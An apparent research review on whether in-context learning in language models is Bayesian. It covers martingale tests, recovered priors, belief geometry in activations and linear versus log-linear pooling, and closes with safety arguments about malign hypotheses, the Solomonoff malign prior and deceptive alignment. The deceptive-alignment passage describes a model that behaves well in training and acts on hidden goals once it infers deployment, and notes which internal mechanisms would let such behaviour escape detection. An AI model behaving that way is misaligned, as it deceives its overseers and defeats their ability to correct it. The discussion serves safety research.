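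Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given the observations so far, a predictor should assign the same distribution to the next observation as to any later one. For a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, the probability of a 1 after a single 1 is 2/3. The probability that the toss after next is a 1 must then be the same:

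$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A predictor that fails this test changes its expectations, on average, just by generating imaginary data. Falck and colleagues call these changes "introspective hallucinations". They would matter, for example, to a company that used a language model to fill in the missing patients in a drug trial.

The researchers gave several language models a list of observations, sampled many continuations and compared them with those of a reference Bayesian model. The results varied by task:

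- With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and continuations of 25, most models mostly passed. GPT-4 failed for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures became more frequent with continuations of 100.
- With 100 numbers from a bell curve, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and the GPT-3 models clearly failed. GPT-3.5 did better on that test but departed from the reference model in other settings.
- With 80 patient records in words, each giving a symptom and a diagnosis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

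Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank as the number of tosses in the prompt grew. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate. Tempering alone would not account for this, because a fixed temperature would increase the uncertainty without changing how quickly it shrinks. GPT-3 with 170 billion parameters and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

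The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. For exchangeable data, that describes the failures fairly. But a language model has to infer from the prompt that the data are exchangeable, and a Bayesian predictor that assigns some probability to their not being exchangeable can fail the same test. Suppose a coin switches between biases of 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 0.1 before each toss. After a single 1, exact Bayesian inference predicts a 1 with probability 0.644 on the next toss and 0.615 on the one after. Both predictions are correct, but they differ, so the martingale property does not hold.

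So a failure rules out exact inference over processes with independent, identically distributed observations, but the transformer could still be computing a mixture over a wider class, or an approximate mixture whose small errors build up over a long continuation. Falck and colleagues kept the continuations fairly short to limit this buildup.

Log-linear pooling is an unlikely explanation for the failures. After 50 tosses with 15 ones, the linear pool under a uniform prior predicts a 1 with probability 0.308, and the log-linear pool with probability 0.304. A log-linear pool would also be hard to detect with this test. After a single 1, it gives a probability of 0.7311 that the next toss is a 1 and 0.7322 that the one after it is. Detecting that difference would take hundreds of thousands of sampled continuations.

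Later work has applied such tests to TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial datasets to make predictions from tables. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) reviews the results. Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN also fails the martingale test. Ng and colleagues found that it violates even a weaker condition, which requires only that the drift fade as data accumulate. Yet the uncertainty ranges they derived from its predictions contained the true values about as often as they should. Fortini and colleagues proposed still weaker conditions. A small transformer trained on coins gave positive results on one of them, but the tests on TabPFN were inconclusive because they need so many samples. Useful inference thus does not seem to require exact exchangeability.

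### Recovering a network's implicit prior

Aswadi and colleagues use the same link between prediction and inference to find the prior implied by a network's predictions. A Bayes-filtered transformer is trained on sequences generated by drawing a task from a prior and then drawing observations from that task. Most of the small networks discussed so far were trained this way.

Predictive Monte Carlo samples many continuations of a prompt from the network's own predictions. For a coin, the share of 1s in each completed sequence counts as one draw of the bias. Together, the draws approximate the network's implicit posterior, or its implicit prior if the prompt is empty. This can reveal differences that the average prediction does not show. In one of the paper's regression examples, two priors give the same average prediction, but one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has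 two.

For a two-layer transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After a prompt of 32 tosses with five 1s, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one. Aswadi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

The result is also evidence against log-linear pooling over the coin's bias, which would make the predictions too extreme. Starting from an empty prompt, the variance of the predictions after three tosses would be 0.0844, already above the uniform prior's 0.0833, and it would keep growing. The recovered prior would therefore have visible peaks near 0 and 1.

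The researchers then trained networks on urns, linear regression and Markov chains, varying the number of training tasks. With four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the training tasks. On prompts from those tasks, the recovered posteriors matched the memorising predictor's, though less closely for Markov chains. With more tasks, the posteriors moved towards the generalising predictor's. With an intermediate number of tasks, the posteriors first approached the generalising predictor's during training and later the memorising predictor's. The implied posteriors therefore show the same changes that Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues found in predictions.

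In one case, regression with eight training tasks, a prompt from a new task produced a posterior unlike both the memorising and the generalising one. The network may have departed from both predictors, perhaps by using different weights or a prior between the two. Alternatively, the method may have failed, because it assumes that the network's own continuations are at least approximately exchangeable, which Aswadi and colleagues did not verify. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

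Even where the method works, the posterior it recovers is a property of the network's predictions. In *Bayes-filtered transformers*, Wei describes an ideally trained network of this kind as Bayesian by construction, even though it never explicitly represents a posterior. A network that computed the right predictions from the counts alone would pass every test in the coin experiment without representing any candidate bias.

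## Do large language models carry such posteriors?

Large language models carry something like these posteriors. Their activations contain information that changes with the text much as a belief should, and editing that information sometimes changes the output as expected. But no experiment has compared a large model's activations with the exact posterior for ordinary text, because nobody knows what that posterior is. The set of hypotheses is known when a network is trained on coin flips or hidden Markov models, but a news article could come from any combination of author, topic, genre and purpose, and there is no agreed list of these, let alone a prior over them.

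Researchers have found several ways around this, all with drawbacks. They can plant a hidden variable in generated text, which gives an exact posterior but requires training a new network. They can prompt an existing model with a statistical problem whose answer is known, but such a prompt isn't ordinary text. They can also search activations for the shape of a posterior without knowing the hypotheses, or study only how the output changes with the evidence.

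### A hidden variable planted in generated text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used the open language model Gemma-2-2B to write 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea steered the model, adding one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder to its activations to change what it wrote. A hidden state with eight possible values, arranged in a ring, determined which direction was added. At each token the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours.

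An observer who knows all this can compute the exact posterior over the eight states. For each token, the observer runs Gemma-2-2B with each of the eight directions to find how likely the token was under each state, then applies Bayes' rule. This works because Jerpelea made sure that earlier steering could affect a token only through the visible text. The observer's best guess at the state was right 76.2 percent of the time.

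Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone. A ridge regression on its residual stream recovered the observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49. The regression's top state was correct 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

Two control networks help explain this result. The first was trained on unsteered text generated by the same model. Its R² was low, but it still guessed the state better than chance, presumably because the eight directions also affect ordinary text. The second was trained on documents in which the state could jump to any of the other seven with equal probability. On the ring documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 percent.

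Most of what the probe recovers therefore doesn't depend on knowing the ring. However, the second control also has to accumulate evidence about the state to predict its own training text, so it isn't an alternative to Bayesian inference. The difference of 0.08 in R² suggests that the main network learned how the state moves. This difference disappears before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring should help little. In that same part of the documents, the main network's average activations for the eight states contained a circle in the right order. That order fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders, while in both controls it fitted no better than a typical order.

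Jerpelea did not edit any activations, so we don't know whether the network uses the information that the probe found. The study also did not compare the network's next-token predictions with the two pools, although both pools can be computed from the eight steered predictions and the exact posterior, which are available at every token. The hidden state supplies only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, so the pools would nearly agree except on words that one direction makes much more likely than the others do.

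### Statistical problems in the prompt

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve. Its activations lay along one smooth, curved line as the mean varied and along another as the spread varied. Linear classifiers identified which of nine means a list had with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last.

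After 100 numbers, little uncertainty about the curve remains, so this match reveals little about mixing. A sudden change in the numbers is more informative. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and then the mean jumped to 700. The mean of the model's output soon followed, but the output's spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

A mixture would widen in this way. If the old curve keeps a weight of 0.1, a mixture and a log-linear pool with the same weights both have a mean of 660, but the mixture's standard deviation is 156 while the pool's stays at 100. The widening is therefore evidence against a log-linear pool of the old and new curves. It doesn't prove that the model mixes them, because a single wide bell curve would also fit a list that contains both kinds of number.

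Sarfati and colleagues also edited the activations to move the output distribution's mean from 300 towards 700. Moving the activations in a straight line made the distribution much too wide when its mean reached 500, whereas following the curved line kept the spread close to 100. These edits, like those to the Mess3 networks, changed the last layer's activations, so they can't show whether the activations represent a belief or a finished prediction.

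The experiments on days of the week by Wurgaft and colleagues have a similar limitation. In Llama 3.1 8B, distances along the curve of activations correlated with distances between output distributions at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for days of the week, letters and ages. But the uncertain quantity in those tasks is the answer itself, so there are no separate hypotheses whose predictions the model would have to average.

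Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, examined Pythia, Phi-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral models for the geometry of their small networks. They took the last layer's value vectors, which hold the information that attention passes on, and found the axis along which these varied most. On prompts about mixed subjects, position on this axis correlated with the entropy of the next-token prediction, with absolute correlations of 0.32 in Pythia-410M, 0.34 in Phi-2 and 0.59 in Llama-3.2-1B. On mathematics prompts, they were 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51. By the last layer, any model is likely to have information about how confident its prediction will be, so these correlations could arise without a posterior over hypotheses.

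A second experiment used a task whose posterior can be computed. Each prompt labelled up to eight words as positive or negative, and the hypotheses were the possible shares of positive words. Position on the axis correlated with the posterior's entropy at 0.65 to 0.80. But as in the mapping task, an axis that only tracked prompt length could produce such a correlation.

To rule out such explanations, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the words in each prompt, and most of the movement along the axis disappeared. They argue that shuffled labels provide no evidence, so the posterior should not move. But in their formula, the likelihood depends only on the labels, not the words. Shuffling does not change the number of positive labels, so the exact posterior is the same as it was before shuffling. The models seem to have responded to whether the labels fitted the words, which does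 not affect this posterior.

Agarwal and colleagues removed the axis from five layers of Pythia-410M, which reduced the axis's correlation with entropy from 0.27 to 0.07. The accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1 percent, so the model does not need the axis to maintain roughly the same accuracy. Removing random directions instead slightly improved it. They describe the causal role of this geometry as "distributed rather than bottlenecked". The same information is plausibly spread over other directions, but they did not test this.

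### Searching for the shape of a belief

The triangle of beliefs about Mess3's three states is a simplex. With four hypotheses, the simplex is a tetrahedron. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplexes in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. The method groups features that write in similar directions and fits a simplex to each group's activity on web text. Thirteen groups passed a screening for promising candidates, compared with three when Levinson grouped the features at random.

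A simplex does not have to represent a belief. Three features that respond to three different kinds of text can also form a triangle, even if each one carries all the relevant information in its own region. Levinson therefore tested whether the position in the simplex predicted the log-probabilities of 50 possible next tokens better than any single feature did. Three of the 13 groups passed for points near the corners and four for points in the interior. Two passed both tests, so five passed at least one. None of the random groups passed either test. (One caption in the paper mentions a random group that did, but the results it describes do not include one.)

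The test is easier to pass than it may seem, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and can beat every single feature just by combining two unrelated ones. Comparing it with the best pair of features would be fairer. The test also assumes the wrong relation for a mixture. If the predictions at the corners are fixed, a mixture makes each token's probability a linear function of the position. The test uses log-probabilities instead, which is closer to a log-linear pool. Fitting both versions would be a simple way to compare the two pools in a large model, although the predictions at the corners probably vary with the text.

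Only one group passed a prediction test and also responded clearly to steering. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person. When Levinson steered the model towards a corner, another language model identified the intended kind of text with a score of 0.419, compared with 0.358 for the best random group. But position within the interior had no predictive value (an R² of −0.003, against 0.093 for the best single feature). A divided belief would lie in the interior, so this group may just contain separate features for different grammatical persons. Levinson calls the results preliminary and says confirming them would require text with known labels.

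### The model's own ratings

If there is no correct posterior for a text, researchers can still compare a model's activations with its own answers about the text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate emotions such as happiness and sadness from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a short story. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without any question. The typical error was 0.09 on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the activations contain this information even when the model isn't asked for it.

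Steering also changed the ratings. Adding a probe's direction at a single layer had little effect because later layers corrected for it, but adding it at seven layers worked. Adding the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts worked even at one layer. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

However, a rating is not a posterior, and the study averaged over all 11 possible ratings, which hides how the probability is spread. A model that assigns high probability to a story being moderately sad and one that splits its probability between "very sad" and "not sad at all" could both give an average rating of 5. The full distribution of ratings would be more informative, though a spread could also reflect uncertainty about how to use the scale.

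### Several tasks in one prompt

Mixing examples of different tasks in one prompt tests more directly how a model combines hypotheses. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama-3 70B a prompt with 80 sums in random order. The answers were written in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 of each. For the new sum "91 + 83", the model assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 52, 22, 13 and 11 percent.

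Xiong and colleagues describe the output as a linear pool, a weighted sum of the predictions for each task. They present this as a simplification and do not test it against a log-linear pool. The remaining 2 percent, which went to all other answers, allows a rough comparison of the two. A linear pool can't give irrelevant answers more probability than the task that favours them most. A log-linear pool can, because the tasks suppress each other's answers but not answers that are slightly possible under all of them.

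Suppose the model, given examples of only one task, assigned 98.7 percent probability to that task's answer, 0.1 percent to each of the other three tasks' answers and 1 percent to irrelevant answers, which were the same whichever task it was given. A linear pool would leave the irrelevant answers at 1 percent. A log-linear pool with weights that reproduce the ratios between the four correct answers would raise them to about 27 percent. The observed figure of 2 percent is much closer to the linear pool's.

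This is only suggestive, because the single-task figures are assumed. If the sum in the wrong language is by far the most common mistake, a log-linear pool would also give irrelevant answers little probability. Running the model on each task separately would provide the missing figures.

The weights are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 network to return the character at a given position in a string. Each training prompt contained examples for only one position. When they mixed examples for the second and sixth positions in one prompt, the output probabilities roughly followed each task's share of the examples.

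After 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, a Bayesian predictor that expected one task per prompt would favor the more common task by nearly 100 million to 1 if each task gave the other's answer a probability of 1 percent. An output close to 60 and 40 percent instead fits a process that picks a task anew for each example, but the training data contained no such process. The output may be close to these proportions partly because attention averages evidence. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks at once by marking which task each example fits, averaging the marks and using the averages as weights.

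Pretrained models are a different case because web text may well include lists that mix several tasks. Among the Qwen-1.5 models tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally matched each task's share of the examples more closely. After the first token of an answer, models usually continued with only one task. Xiong and colleagues see this as a practical limitation, but a Bayesian mixture also predicts it, because a token that fits only one task rules out the others.

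They also studied task vectors in Llama-3 8B. These are activations that make a model perform a task without examples. The vectors for prompts that mixed tasks lay between those for the separate tasks. When the researchers inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model gave both tasks' answers. But irrelevant answers received more probability than with mixed examples, and the output varied less linearly with the weights. Log-linear pooling would produce both differences, but so could inserting a vector unlike those the model normally produces. The differences therefore show only that averaging task vectors does not fully reproduce what the model does with mixed examples.

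### Context and steering as shifts in log-odds

If a model holds a belief about a concept, examples in the context and edits to the activations should both change it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that their effects add up in log-odds:

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{1 - P(c \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

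Here c is a concept such as a narcissistic persona, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b represents the prior log-odds, and a and γ set the size of the two effects. If the examples were independent and the model applied Bayes' rule exactly, α would be zero. With α = 0.5, going from 4 to 64 examples makes the evidence 4 times as strong instead of 16 times.

The main tests used five personas and Llama-3.1-8B. Each example asked whether the model would say a certain statement and gave the answer that fit the persona. The formula's predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit the formula. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed before the persona's answers became more likely than the alternative, with a correlation of 0.97.

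"Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only raised the logit of "Yes" could not have produced these results. The steering must have changed something that the model then combined with the statement. This is better causal evidence for an internal belief than an edit that directly promotes one token would provide.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence. The formula can't confirm this interpretation, because a constant shift in log-odds could equally represent extra evidence. It also describes average behaviour better than individual responses, and it fails when the steering is very strong. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

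These results also do not show how the model pools predictions. The formula assumes that the persona fully determines the answer, so the probability of the answer equals the posterior and there are no predictions to average.

### Decodable, predictive or causal

The table grades the evidence by whether researchers could read a belief from the activations, whether that belief predicted the model's behaviour, and whether changing the belief changed the behaviour.

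| Study | Standard of comparison | Decodable | Predicts behaviour | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerpelea | Exact posterior | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Known bell curve | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the last layer |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Entropy | Partly | Weakly | No clear effect |
| Levinson | None | Candidates only | 5 of 13 groups | Weak, in one group |
| Bigelow and colleagues (stories) | Model's own ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
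| Xiong and colleagues | Shares of examples | Partly | Roughly | Partly |
| Bigelow and colleagues (personas) | Fitted formula | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

Decoding a posterior from a model is the weakest evidence that the model carries one, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The same applies to the features that Concept Component Analysis extracts. Predicting behaviour with a Bayesian formula is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that inference is exact, because a fitted formula can also match a model that has the wrong prior or updates too slowly. Several language models that learn well from examples fail the martingale test. The causal results are the most convincing, but the successful ones involve ratings, personas or a nearly finished prediction rather than an exact posterior over hypotheses about ordinary text.

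The experiments in which language models read sequences from hidden Markov models come closer, because the edited beliefs had known correct values, but those sequences were not ordinary text either. Jerpelea's documents could provide both known correct values and ordinary text. Researchers could edit the network's belief about the planted state in a middle layer, then compare its next-token probabilities with both pools of the eight steered predictions. The evidence from existing language models also needs updating, because the newest models with positive results date from 2024 and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

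## What would an internal mixture mean for arguments about malign hypotheses?

An internal mixture would give a network weights that grow when a hypothesis predicts well, which arguments about malign hypotheses require. But the hypotheses in the experiments are processes that might have produced the context, while the arguments concern programs that compete to be the predictor. Applying the experimental results to these arguments takes a further assumption, and every candidate assumption is disputed.

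### The malign-prior argument

Solomonoff induction is an idealised form of Bayesian prediction whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Each program starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can calculate the resulting Bayesian mixture exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for ideal prediction.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such a predictor could be dangerous, and Xu (2020) explains the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type. One program simulates our universe from the beginning and outputs what that person types. The laws of physics may be short, but the instructions for finding one keyboard in the universe are long.

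Another program simulates a simpler universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants work out that someone elsewhere uses Solomonoff induction for important decisions. They simulate that person's world and place the matching data where a short program would read it. The program predicts well until a decision the inhabitants care about, when they change the data to suit themselves.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the turn follows from the reasoning of the inhabitants of the universe the program specifies and doesn't have to be written in. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with such inhabitants, while any program that fits the data behind an important decision needs about a million bytes. The inhabitants can also concentrate on the users they are best placed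 to influence. Xu guesses that this gains them a factor of a million to a billion, and a further factor of a thousand if they ignore unimportant decisions. Together, these gains are equivalent to shortening the program by 30 to 40 bits.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this comparison. The inhabitants also have to pick out the right keyboard in the right world, so this adds to the complexity of both programs. If the inhabitants choose at random among important and exploitable worlds, a program could make the same random choice directly, without simulating them. They think this program would be much simpler. That depends on whether defining such worlds takes less code than specifying a universe whose inhabitants would arrive at a definition themselves, which nobody seems to have calculated.

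In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before, for a different reason. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it needs extra bits to rule out data from places such as the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would already exclude some of that data, so a hypothesis that includes them needs fewer of those bits. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the simulators' universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly early and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes.

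In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist points out that no program can run Solomonoff induction exactly or simulate anyone who does, so at best the inhabitants could reason about approximations.

### What the weights do

The argument relies on a mixture in two places, and the first is how a hypothesis gains weight. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 1 percent and gives each of the next ten tokens twice the probability that its rivals do. Its odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, so its weight becomes 91 percent. If the next token is one to which it gave probability 0.001 and its rivals gave 0.5, its odds fall by a factor of 500 and its weight drops to about 2 percent.

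In a Bayesian mixture, a malign hypothesis's weight limits its influence on the prediction. Suppose the hypothesis gives a harmful token probability 0.9 and its rivals give it 0.001. If the hypothesis has a weight of 1 percent, the mixture gives the token a probability of about 1 percent. At a weight of 91 percent, that probability is about 82 percent. The mixture lowers the hypothesis's weight only after the correct token appears, which may be too late if someone has already acted on the prediction.

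A malign hypothesis that predicts well gains weight only relative to hypotheses that predict less well. An honest program that makes the same predictions until the malign one turns treacherous gains just as much, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. This is why so much of the debate is about program length, which determines the prior weights.

Mixtures also come with a guarantee that limits the number of errors but not their timing. If the true process has prior weight w, the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that of the true process by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a 100-bit program, the limit is 100 bits over any number of tokens. Giving probability 0.001 to a token that deserves 0.5 adds about 9 bits of loss when that token occurs, so the guarantee leaves room for about eleven such errors. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant relied on a bound of this kind,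 and another replied that a hypothesis with goals could save its errors for the moments that matter. Eleven errors would be negligible in a weather forecast, but a single error might do serious harm in a system that makes irreversible decisions.

### Can summed logits block the argument?

In a network with an additive readout, a component's contribution to the logits doesn't automatically grow when its last prediction was good. Gradient descent changes each contribution according to its effect on the loss of the whole sum, not according to how well that component would have predicted alone. So a component has no obvious way to gain influence by predicting ten tokens well and then exploit that influence on the eleventh.

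Without weights on hypotheses, nothing limits how much one component can influence the prediction. A hypothesis with a weight of 1 percent in a mixture can raise a token's probability by at most one percentage point. When logits are summed instead, a component that adds 7 nats to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.1 percent to 52 percent, however poorly that component has predicted so far.

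The layers before the readout may compute the mixture weights. Hand-built transformers show that this is possible, and small trained networks often predict as if they do. The additive form of the readout therefore can't refute the malign-prior argument.

If a network computed posterior weights and then pooled log-probabilities, the pooling would give little protection against a malign hypothesis. A log-linear pool limits a hypothesis's influence while its weight is small, but the argument is about a malign hypothesis that already has a large weight. When that weight is 91 percent, the pool gives the harmful token a probability of 80 percent, compared with 82 percent under the mixture.

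A hypothesis with a small weight in the mixture can still matter if another process, such as reinforcement learning, exploits the predictor. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning while penalising it for departing from a base model that only predicts text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty becomes unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem matters in practice, although the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure they predicted.

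The mixture formula shows one way this could happen. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1 percent, the mixture gives any text at least 1 percent of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The penalty for imitating this hypothesis from start to finish is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the text is. The mixture is more permissive here than the log-linear pool, under which the first choice in the example would already incur a penalty of 5.8 nats.

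### Hypotheses in a context and programs in competition

The experiments support the claim that the network computes a posterior over processes that could have produced the context, such as coins, Markov chains and tasks. The network recomputes this posterior for each context, so a hypothesis that reaches 91 percent by the end of one context is back at 1 percent at the start of the next.

Within a context, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting well, but that weight doesn't carry over to the next context. When the source changed partway through a sequence, Feder and Urbanke's networks had about the same loss as a Bayesian predictor that kept relying on the old evidence. A tempered posterior would only make the weight build up more slowly.

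Solomonoff induction includes every program from the outset, whereas a transformer has to learn whatever it needs to compute a hypothesis's predictions, and training tends to keep this only if it lowers the loss. The network may then store only a position along a direction in the residual stream, representing a value such as a coin bias of 0.8 rather than an agent that can make plans.

Computing time is another difference. A forward pass does a fixed amount of work, far too little to simulate a universe in which life evolves. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that a limit on running time would usually exclude even our own universe as a hypothesis. A malign hypothesis inside a network would have to be something that needs less computation, such as an agent that reasons about possible simulators without simulating them.

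Some writers think this is enough. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument doesn't require Solomonoff induction. A review published with Xu's post names three conditions that could also hold for neural networks: the predictor prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to work out who might be simulating it. Experiments with coins and hidden Markov models don't test the last condition.

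### Hypotheses that are themselves agents

The argument would carry over to language models more easily if some of the hypotheses in a context were agents. This is plausible, because people wrote most of the text and people have goals. The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a model can move towards a narcissistic persona as it sees more examples of it. A context could likewise make it somewhat probable that the writer is cooperating only for now. If that possibility has a weight of 5 percent, and such a writer would choose a harmful action 90 percent of the time, a mixture chooses it at least 4.5 percent of the time, even if no programs are competing.

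Still, this agent would be a model of a writer, with the writer's goals rather than a plan to steer the network. Cohen and Hutter argue that when a network imitates human planning, it produces a plan for the human's situation, and nothing inside the network carries it out. They also argue that if a network faithfully imitates a human writing a story about an artificial superintelligence taking over the world, the story won't contain a plan that works, because the human doesn't know one.

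These replies concern human extinction and are weaker against lesser harms. If a model's outputs control a computer, a model that imitates a dishonest employee could do the same damage as a real one. There is little evidence for agents of this kind, though. The persona experiments measured answers to yes-or-no questions, not long-term plans.

### A variable for training and deployment

A network might also infer whether it is still in training from evidence such as a date in the context, and it could track the answer like any other hidden state. In the deceptive alignment argument, which Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019, a model with goals of its own behaves well during training so that training doesn't change those goals, then pursues them in deployment. This requires the model to have a belief about its situation, but not to average anything.

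Averaging would make such a model easier to catch. Suppose that during training it assigns a 1 percent probability to being in deployment, and that it would take a harmful action 90 percent of the time in deployment and 0.1 percent of the time in training. If it mixes the two policies, it takes the action about 1 percent of the time during training, ten times the 0.1 percent rate, and training would tend to reduce that rate. With a log-linear pool, the rate would be 0.11 percent, which is hard to distinguish from 0.1 percent. A model that acted only on the likelier situation would stay at 0.1 percent and give no sign of its deployment policy. Evidence that networks select a hypothesis, as in the selective induction heads, is therefore more worrying here than evidence that they average.

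Cohen and Hutter doubt that imitation training would produce a deceptive model. They argue that a subroutine that exists because it improves predictions does not need to represent a world that continues after the next weight update. During training, its only useful function would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, and a constant could do that equally well. Gradient updates should therefore degrade the subroutine or put it to better use. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, and it covers only imitation. Many language models later go through reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in the 2019 paper come from that setting.

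The studies of belief states did not look for a variable of this kind, although their probes and edits would suit the question.

### Is training itself a kind of Solomonoff induction?

The closest parallel to the original argument would be a training process that approximates a posterior over programs. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalise in ways people don't endorse. He considers this an alignment problem.

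Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, provides some of the mathematics. Bayesian learning here means starting with a uniform prior over a network's weights and averaging the predictions of all settings by their posterior. For any particular setting w\* and tolerance ε, the expected loss over N data points satisfies

$$\text{loss of the average} \le C + N\varepsilon + \text{loss of } w^*.$$

C measures how rare it is for a network to behave like w\*. If one weight setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches w\*'s log-probabilities to within ε on every input, C is 1,000 bits. C plays the role here that program length has in Solomonoff induction, and the bound holds even if the kind of data changes after training.

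It is an open question whether Bayesian learning on neural networks is equivalent to induction over programs with limited time and memory. Bushnaq guesses that the induction can match the learning on any network, apart from an overhead for describing the architecture. The converse is probably false for some architectures. It may hold for transformers that feed their outputs back as inputs, but the proof turned out harder than Bushnaq expected.

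A detailed reply to Bushnaq's earlier sketch, *Proof idea* (2025), questions whether such a link exists. In the standard results, program length matters only because the chosen prior depends on it. When the hypotheses are continuous weights, the prior contributes a constant to the error bound, while another term grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. With a lot of data, program length may therefore have little to do with which networks the posterior favours.

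Actual training also differs from Bayesian learning. Bushnaq calls gradient descent a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of it and points to parity problems, where the task is to determine whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the inputs is odd. Bayesian learning can solve these in cases where gradient descent can't. Mingard's results suggest that the two roughly match for functions that fit a training set, so the comparison still has some basis. But training could also produce a malign network merely because an imperfect search came across it. Demski (2021), in *formal inner alignment prospectus*, separates this problem from flaws in the prior, since a better prior would not remove it.

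Training returns a single network, so even perfectly Bayesian training would give malign programs a different kind of influence than a mixture would. If malign programs held 1 percent of the posterior and training drew a network at random from it, 1 percent of training runs would produce a malign network and the rest would be unaffected. In a mixture, every prediction would be slightly exposed to the malign programs. The average risk on the first prediction is the same in both cases, but a malign network would keep full control of later predictions, because it contains no other programs that could gain weight after its first error.

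### Cohen's proposal

The weights could also serve as a safeguard. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) proposes a predictor that asks for help when plausible models disagree. The accompanying paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), works this out for a system that imitates a human. The system keeps a posterior over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It considers only policies whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all policies at least as probable. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, and asks the human with the remaining probability.

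Suppose a malign policy has 91 percent of the weight and assigns probability 0.9 to a harmful action, while the honest policy has the other 9 percent and assigns it 0.001. A mixture would take the harmful action with probability 0.82. Cohen's system takes it with probability 0.001, takes the only alternative with probability 0.1, and otherwise asks the human. This works as long as α is small enough to keep the honest policy in the set of policies the system considers.

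In the discussion of Cohen's post, Christiano worries about how small that might have to be. If the shortest malign model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with about 10³⁰ times as much weight, and a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be far too many to ask. Cohen expects the malign model to be longer, because it must work out the honest answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replies that a part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole, since a short program may generate a long one and then run it.

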